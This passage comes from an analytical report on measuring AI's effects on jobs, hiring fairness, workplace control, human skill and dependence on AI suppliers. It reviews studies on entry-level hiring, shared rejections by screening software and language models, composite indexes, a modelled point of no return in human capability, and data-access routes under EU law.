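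In Denmark too, young workers' share of jobs fell in several exposed occupations, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Given the margin of error, the extra fall at those workplaces could be at most a third of a percentage point. They make up about 43% of the total, so chatbots could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of an overall decline of about 0.6 points, or under a quarter.

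This approach accounts for interest rates and the end of the hiring boom by comparing employers that faced the same economy. It can't detect a hiring freeze at firms that expected AI to replace juniors but hadn't yet adopted it. Its data also end in 2024, and the US gap has widened since then. The Danish and American results could therefore both be right.

More recently, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also found no clear effect on US unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking did not change the result. Unemployment figures can miss lost openings, though, because a graduate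 who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed.

Other researchers put more weight on a general slowdown in hiring. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes much of graduates' difficulty finding work to a low hiring rate and finds no large job losses from AI in high-tech industries. But those industries employ only about 5.6% of US workers, and many jobs exposed to AI are elsewhere.

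The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* compared five possible causes of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds, including weaker overall demand for labour, a shrinking manufacturing sector and growing demand for AI jobs. According to Higher Ed Dive, its economists attributed about a third of the rise to greater demand for AI skills. That would mean employers were asking more of applicants, which is different from replacing workers with software.

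Much larger estimates of lost jobs come from extending old trends. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the 2005–2019 growth trend had continued. That trend is a weak baseline because it also leaves out higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, both of which the two organizations name as possible causes of the shortfall.

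AI may also have helped some people into new work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release. Those who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes' earnings. The link between chatbot use and changing occupation was strongest for moves into IT support, and to some extent office work, where newcomers don't need formal qualifications. They found no such link for teachers or accountants, who need years of training.

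Of the findings in these studies, these moves come closest to a rise in the outside-option index. But some people may have started using chatbots because they had changed jobs and needed help with unfamiliar work. People also often change occupation to earn more, with or without AI.

The evidence that US employers have cut entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI is fairly strong, at least for large firms. It is much less clear how much of the decline AI caused. People who miss out on a first job can also miss the training that leads to later ones.

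### When every employer rejects the same person

Applicants can lose openings even if the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose five employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all five use the same filter, it is 50%. Each employer rejects half its applicants in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own records.

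A simple indicator divides the observed share of people whom every employer rejected by the share expected from independent decisions:

Observed-to-expected ratio = share rejected everywhere / product of the employers' rejection rates

A ratio of 1 is what independent decisions would produce. In the example, the identical filter gives 50 / 3.125 = 16.

The ratio can be high without any shared software, because some applicants are better qualified than others. Suppose half the applicants are strong and half are weak, and five employers each reject 20% of the strong ones and 80% of the weak ones. If the employers judge each person independently, all five reject about 16% of applicants. That is 5.2 times the 3.1% expected if every applicant faced the average rejection rate of 50%. To attribute a high ratio to shared software, researchers need to compare equally qualified people or show that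 the ratio is lower when employers use different methods.

In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed with a theoretical model that employers as a group can end up with worse hires when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before. One reason is that a second employer using the same ranking repeats the first one's mistakes instead of offering a second opinion. In 2022, Bommasani and others proposed the observed-to-expected ratio as a measure of shared failures. In 2023, Toups and others applied the idea to commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. They found that all the systems failed the same people more often than chance would predict, and that improving one system rarely helped those people.

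### Applicants to 156 employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tracked real applicants across employers using records from pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on online games and advised employers whom to consider. The data cover 3.4 million people who applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, so most of the decisions predate ChatGPT. The researchers counted advice against an applicant as a rejection because employers with thousands of applications rarely looked at those applicants again.

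Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% for all ten. If the decisions had been independent, each position would have had to reject about 72% of applicants to produce that figure, but the average rejection rate was 42%. However, people who apply ten times are often those who keep getting rejected, so they may be weaker candidates than average or may choose more competitive jobs.

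The shared system could also cause repeated rejections directly. Several companies used some of the same scoring models, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by another. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could hurt an applicant's later applications during that time.

Bommasani and colleagues calculated that if everyone had applied for every position, each applicant would have been recommended by at least one model. However, to reduce their chance of total rejection below 0.1%, people would have had to apply for 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Having to send 25 applications is a poor option for someone who needs work this month.

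The researchers also checked an older experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 applications to large US firms. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was very close to what they would expect if each firm had decided independently. But those applicants were invented and probably varied less in quality than real ones, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of shared software.

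Averages across employers can also hide disparities in individual positions. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators usually look more closely when this ratio falls below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The software passed this test overall, but when the researchers examined positions separately, about 11% of them failed it for Black applicants.

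### Language models as recruiters

Employers increasingly use language models to read applications. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If five firms chose applicants independently at random, 24% of applicants (0.75⁵) would get no interview, compared with 75% if all five used the same ranking. In the simulations, firms that used different models from the same developer excluded somewhat more people than firms that picked models at random, but the difference was small compared with the effect of all firms using one model.

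In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten downloadable models from ten developers. For jobs in 76 occupations, each model chose which of two artificial applicants to interview. The researchers compared each model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it.

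Part of this increase occurred because post-trained models were better at matching applicants' skills to the job and so agreed more often. But they were also 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models. Exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by age, race and gender, with age accounting for most of the variation. An older applicant might therefore gain little from applying to employers that use different models.

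How employers use the models also matters. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined cases in which two models were both wrong. When leading models had to choose an applicant, they made the same mistake more than 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When models could decline to choose, they agreed less often than expected by chance. Letting the software pass difficult cases to a person might therefore reduce repeated refusals, provided the person doesn't just approve whatever it suggests.

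None of these experiments shows how many real people language models have excluded. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also questions whether shared rankings reduce the total number of people hired. If five firms with one vacancy each rank the same ten applicants identically, the first firm hires the top applicant, the second hires the next, and so on. Five people get jobs, as they would if the firms' rankings had differed.

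This is a good objection to using interview rejections to estimate job losses, but it is less reassuring for the people at the bottom of the ranking. With a shared ranking, the same people could miss out every time. If firms judged applicants differently, someone ranked last by one firm might come first at another, and different people might miss out each year.

### What Mobley v. Workday could reveal

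Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was turned down each time. In a US lawsuit against the company, he alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says the employers who use it make the hiring decisions.

In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claims against Workday to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The judge later ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

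Mobley's own rejections can't show that either, because 100 independent employers might also have turned him down. If researchers could get a list of customers, they could compare similar applicants at employers with the AI features on and off, then calculate the observed-to-expected ratio for each group. They would also need applicants' records across employers, with personal details protected.

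### Software that manages people

Once people are hired, software may control much of their working day. Algorithmic management means using software to do some of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting schedules, monitoring staff or rating their performance. Workers may no longer be able to choose the order of their tasks, swap a shift or challenge a bad rating.

In *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD reported a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries. About 90% of those in the United States said their firm used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The definition includes ordinary software, so these figures do not measure AI use specifically. A firm that uses a program only to assign shifts also counts the same as one that tracks every keystroke.

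Over a quarter of managers whose firms used the tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and a similar share said they couldn't easily follow the software's logic. Workers have little chance of successfully contesting a decision their manager can't explain.

The OECD surveyed managers, who see the benefits of these tools more directly than the people being monitored. They may call something advice that a worker experiences as an order. Workers' reports can also be incomplete, because they may not know that software is tracking them. When the European Commission's research centre surveyed about 70,000 workers in 2024 and 2025, more than a third reported digital monitoring of their working hours. That figure can't be compared directly with the OECD's, because the questions and countries differ. A better survey would ask managers and workers at the same firms the same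 questions.

The Danish study asked workers about their tasks, but not about monitoring. Its results suggest that many people decide for themselves whether to use AI. Among workers whose employers offered no encouragement, chatbot or training, about 41% had used a chatbot at work. About 6% of employers banned chatbots. Among users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks, but the survey did not establish who chose those tasks. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure.

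AI also created work for people who had not chosen to use it. About 4% of non-users reported new workloads because of chatbots. Among teachers who had never used one, the figure was 10%, largely because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use.

### Whether workers can contest a decision

Software can be harder to challenge when it comes from an outside supplier. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that employers, worker representatives and regulators may be unable to inspect a supplier's system because several companies hold different parts of the data and documentation. Marciniak gives no survey evidence on how often this happens. Marciniak also cites research that links robots to fewer workplace injuries, so automation can improve working conditions even as it reduces people's control.

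An organisation could measure contestability directly by checking what share of its wrong decisions are corrected. Suppose a warehouse's software issues 1,000 warnings for slow work, and an independent review finds that 100 were unjustified. Workers challenge 40 of these, and managers withdraw 25, so the warehouse has corrected 25% of its unjustified warnings. The success rate of challenges would be 63%, but that figure leaves out the 60 unjustified warnings that nobody challenged. Some workers may not have known they could object, and others may have feared the consequences.

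Employment and hiring figures get a partial grade for measuring openings, because they record the jobs people took rather than all the jobs they could have had. The outside-option index also gets a partial grade for measurement. The payroll, government and Danish studies get a partial grade for attribution, because their comparison groups may have differed in other ways, and the figure of 1.5 million missing jobs gets a poor grade for attribution.

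The observed-to-expected ratio for repeated refusals gets a partial grade for measurement because differences in applicants' quality can raise it. The pymetrics study gets a partial grade for attribution. The experiments with language models are good evidence that shared models can produce shared rejections, but they are poor at measuring how many applicants have lost real openings.

Surveys are graded partial for measuring control over tasks if they ask what workers can decide or contest, and poor if they ask only whether a firm uses the software. They are graded poor for attribution because they don't compare workers' control with what it would have been under a human manager.

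## Combining the indicators and getting the data

A hospital group that ran all the tests described so far might learn that its clinics can choose among many AI suppliers but their radiologists can no longer read scans without AI. Managers and ministers often want one number that sums up such results. To produce it, someone has to decide how much having more of one kind of choice makes up for having less of another.

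### How the average changes the ranking

Suppose researchers score two sectors from 0 (no usable choice) to 100.

| Sector | Choice of suppliers | Unaided skill | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reading | 90 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Contract drafting | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the two scores. It ranks scan reading higher, because a wide choice of suppliers offsets the complete loss of skill. The geometric mean is the square root of the two scores' product, so a zero on either measure makes the result zero, and contract drafting ranks higher.

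Weights can also reverse the order. If suppliers have weight w in the arithmetic mean, scan reading scores 90w, while contract drafting scores 40 at any weight. Scan reading therefore scores higher only if w is more than about 44%.

The standard guide to combining indicators is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It calls weights "essentially value judgements", including equal weights. An index with eight equally weighted indicators of supplier choice and two of skill would give supplier choice 80% of the weight. The handbook also warns that giving more weight to better data favours whatever is easiest to collect. For AI, that would often mean market shares, which are a poor measure of lost options in the model market.

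A geometric mean limits this offsetting but doesn't prevent it. A sector with 80 for suppliers and 20 for skill also scores 40. According to the OECD, neither mean is suitable if no number of suppliers should make up for lost skill. It suggests comparing cases one indicator at a time instead. Here each sector scores higher on one indicator, so with equal weights they tie.

Anyone who still wants an index can test how easily its rankings change. The handbook recommends recalculating the index with different indicators, scales, weights and averaging methods, then publishing the resulting range of ranks.

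### Indexes published so far

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the index's second edition, ranks 135 countries and jurisdictions on AI policy, civil society engagement and background conditions such as the rule of law. An independent audit tested the ranking by recalculating it in 47 ways. Norway's first place was secure, but South Africa, ranked 77th, had a published range of 48th to 79th. Even among the methods closest to the original, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

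Using geometric means changed the ranking most, because many countries scored zero on at least one measure. To reduce this effect, the auditors added 50 to each score before taking the geometric mean, then subtracted 50 from the result. The same adjustment would give scan reading a score of 34 instead of 0, still below contract drafting.

Removing the share of low-carbon electricity changed the ranks more than removing any other indicator. A country could therefore raise its rank in an index of responsible AI by closing coal plants. The index measures governance, so it would be a poor measure of lost options no matter how its designers averaged the scores.

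Other indexes also measure something different. The OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026) covers national AI capabilities and policy. The Digital Dependence Index comes closer. According to the University of Bonn's *Europe's Digital Dependence Is Rising* (2026), the EU's dependence rose by 0.5 percentage points between 2010 and 2023, while China's fell by almost 11 points and the United States' by 6. However, this index covers digital technology in general, and its data end soon after ChatGPT's release. It also focuses on foreign supply, but a European company with five competing American suppliers may have more choice than one with a single European supplier.

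*The AI Matrix Framework*, based on work by Simpson (2026), separates access to AI from the agency people gain from it. It measures access as the number of conversations with Claude per person, on a logarithmic scale, and agency by combining four indicators of how people use Claude. This separation addresses Krueger's objection to adoption figures. However, the data come from one company's product and can't show what users could do without it.

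Researchers have also proposed an index of the power that technology companies, governments, universities and civil society hold over one another. It would score each group's resources, how it uses them, what behaviour it can influence and how strongly. The index is still only a framework, and experts would have to choose its indicators. Its scores could also change while everyone's options stay the same, because it would measure power over others. The *Tracking AI Influence* dashboard has a similar limitation, since its stated aim is to monitor AI's influence over important functions of society.

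A profile avoids most of these problems by keeping the scores separate. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) does this with the OECD.AI Index, comparing each of a country's five component scores with the median for 38 countries. A profile of the two sectors above would show that scan reading has many suppliers but no fallback.

### A modelled point of no return

A gradual loss would be more urgent if it began to feed on itself at some point. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, look for such a threshold with two linked equations. H is human capability and D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI, both from 0 to 1:

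dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation gives how people's capability changes over time. They learn at a rate set by α, but only from tasks they still do themselves, and they forget at a rate set by β as they delegate. The small number ε lets someone with no skill start learning. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, exceeds people's own, and it also grows when other people delegate. The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

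If α is 0.05, β is 0.02 and ε is 0.01, a person with a capability of 0.8 improves when they delegate 20% of their tasks, because practice adds 0.0065 per period and forgetting removes 0.0032. If they delegate half, their capability declines, because practice adds only 0.0041 and forgetting removes 0.0080. This decline makes the AI look better by comparison, which encourages them to delegate more.

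Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 periods. Average capability ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, but at 0.16 when K was 0.90. They put the threshold for K at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. When they changed the other settings, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92.

This threshold depends on the simulation as well as the equations. In the equations alone, full human capability stays stable until K reaches 1. The lower threshold appears only when random variation pushes some simulated people into dependence. They also start with a capability of about 0.8, so the threshold may partly reflect when the AI overtakes them.

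The forgetting rates have a weak basis. The researchers estimated each of four rates from a single result, which a model can always match exactly. One result was the 17% gap in the Turkish maths exam, but the lower-scoring students had learned less than their classmates, which is different from forgetting. Another was the fall in detection among Polish doctors, but results from the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial would have given a much lower rate.

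Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to school maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. These data provide little evidence about AI. For the OECD average, the model fitted only slightly better than a smooth curve of decline, so the scores are barely stronger evidence for a sudden collapse than for a gradual one.

The claim that people could hardly recover is also doubtful. Park and colleagues estimate that people would need about 2,000 periods without AI to go from zero to half of full capability. Solving their equation with the values they give yields about 92 periods, because learning speeds up as skill returns.

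They describe the threshold as a hypothesis and propose testing whether capability drops suddenly as AI improves and whether it stays low after people stop using AI. No study has yet followed people at several levels of delegation for long enough to find out.

Simpler cut-offs have the same weakness. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) divides the AI's performance alone by the joint performance of person and AI, and labels ratios from 0.8 to 1 "AI-dominated". In the earlier example, software found 90% of tumours and the clinic found 98% with a radiologist's help. The ratio is 0.92, so the clinic would count as AI-dominated even though the radiologist caught 80% of the tumours the software missed. The cut-offs come from a simulation, and nobody has shown that people with ratios above 0.8 cope worse without AI.

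### Who has the data

Detecting a threshold, or even a steady decline, requires data that different organisations hold. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of Stanford University's annual review, lists the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact among the things struggling to keep pace with the technology.

| Holder | What it publishes | Existing route to more | Main objection |
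|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Summaries of usage, little on retention | Information requests by the EU's AI Office | Conversations are private, and retention figures help competitors |
| Cloud companies | Prices and revenue, little on migration | Inquiries by competition authorities | Customer contracts are confidential |
| Employers | Very few tests of unaided work | Competence rules in safety-critical jobs | Low scores could harm workers or be used in lawsuits |
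| Statistical offices | AI adoption, jobs and pay | New survey questions and linked records | Confidentiality, cost and the burden on firms |
| Regulators | Decisions and some incident data | Incident reports under the EU's AI Act | Trade secrets and open investigations |

Burnat and Davidson point to Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act as a way to get data from AI companies. These articles let the AI Office request information, evaluate models and require changes. The powers exist to check whether developers comply with the Act, so it is unclear whether the office could use them to ask how many users struggle without a chatbot. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a more promising template because it gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it was not written for AI models that companies sell to businesses. Burnat and Davidson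 report that even on social media, technical restrictions have blocked the independent checks that transparency rules assume.

Privacy is a good reason not to release conversations, but companies can still publish totals. *Who's in Charge?* reported rates from 1.5 million conversations this way. Outsiders can't check how the company classified those conversations, but an independent researcher could check the classifications inside the company's systems and take away only the totals.

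Figures on how many customers switch cloud providers are hard to get without an official inquiry like the British one, which found very low switching rates. The EU's Data Act requires providers to help customers leave, but not to publish how many do. Authorities could keep individual contracts confidential by releasing only averages across many customers.

Employers could provide the most useful data, since they can test people without AI. Aviation offers a partial precedent. Park and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends more manual flying during quiet phases of flight, but this recommendation doesn't require airlines to report how well pilots do. Employers may also fear that records showing people perform poorly without AI would count against them in court. Reporting results for groups rather than individuals would help with the first objection in the table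 but not the second.

The law already protects confidential answers given to statistical offices, and the Danish study showed what these offices can learn by linking a survey to pay records. They could add a question on whether workers could finish their usual tasks without AI, although the answers would still be self-reports. Their figures also arrive slowly, as with the OECD.AI Index published in 2026, which describes 2024.

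Regulators' incident reports can also miss dependence on AI. Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents with high-risk systems, so a clinic that can no longer work without AI has nothing to report as long as the software keeps running.

### When an indicator becomes a target

Suppose a health ministry requires every clinic to have two AI suppliers, to protect against lock-in. Each clinic signs a cheap standby contract with a second supplier and never sends it a scan. The share of clinics with two suppliers rises from 30% to 100%, but no clinic can leave its main supplier any faster than before. The indicator was partly informative before the rule, because clinics that paid for a second supplier usually wanted to use it, but now a second contract only shows that a clinic complied.

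Burnat and Davidson describe a related pattern, which they call proxy compliance. In their model, a supplier provides only as much documentation as buyers demand. When switching becomes harder, the supplier does less to prevent harm but provides the same documentation, so counting documents would miss the decline. They add that outside audits can fail in the same way, because auditors and the companies they check may both benefit from the appearance of rigour.

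Counting sovereign AI projects as progress toward national independence can be misleading. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports that Stanford researchers examined "sovereign AI" products from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. Governments that bought them often gained control over where their systems ran and which country's law applied, but still depended on the same American technology.

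Asking organisations how independent they are is also unreliable. In IBM's *The Digital Sovereignty Index* (2026), 82% of respondents were confident that they could prove control over their technology and data, but only 26% could meet the strongest standard of proof. IBM sells products in this market, so it has an interest in finding such a gap.

The ministry could instead measure the share of scans that each clinic's second supplier read in the past year. Clinics could still send that supplier only the easiest scans, so the ministry would have to select at random which scans to send. It could also track a measure that isn't tied to any reward, such as how long a trial migration takes. If every clinic has two suppliers but migration is as slow as ever, the rule has probably changed the clinics' paperwork without making it easier for them to switch.

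### A minimal measurement plan

A hospital group about to introduce scan-reading software could start with three measurements: how well its radiologists read scans unaided, how long it takes to switch from its existing software supplier in a trial, and how many junior readers it hires. To complete the baseline, it should randomly choose half its clinics to wait two years for the software.

Skill tests every six months would be frequent enough to catch a decline before it had lasted for years. A trial migration is expensive, so once a year is more realistic, and hiring figures are also easiest to compare over a full year. The group should report the three results separately. It should also record anything the clinics can do that they couldn't before, such as reading urgent scans overnight, because measuring only losses would miss any gains. Moon and Boudreaux would add a record of who can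 settle each important decision.

Before the first test, the group also needs to state what result would count as no loss. The 95% confidence interval for the change in unaided detection, relative to the waiting clinics, should exclude a fall of 5 percentage points or more. It isn't enough for the difference to be statistically non-significant, because a very small study would almost always meet that standard.

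Suppose detection starts at about 90% and falls by 1 point more at the clinics with AI. If each half of the group reads 400 scans with tumours in each round, the range runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of 5, and the result is inconclusive. With 1,600 scans, it runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of 2, which counts as no loss. In practice, each half would need to read somewhat more scans than this, because scans read by the same radiologist are not independent. The Norwegian trial would have failed this test, since its range included a fall of slightly more than 5 points.

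The 5-point limit is a judgement. It would allow radiologists working alone to miss 15 tumours in every 100 instead of 10, and a clinic that relies on them during outages might reasonably set the limit at 2 points. If detection again fell by 1 point, showing that the fall was within the stricter limit would take about 14,000 scans with tumours in each half of the group, so the group would probably have to run the test jointly with other hospitals.
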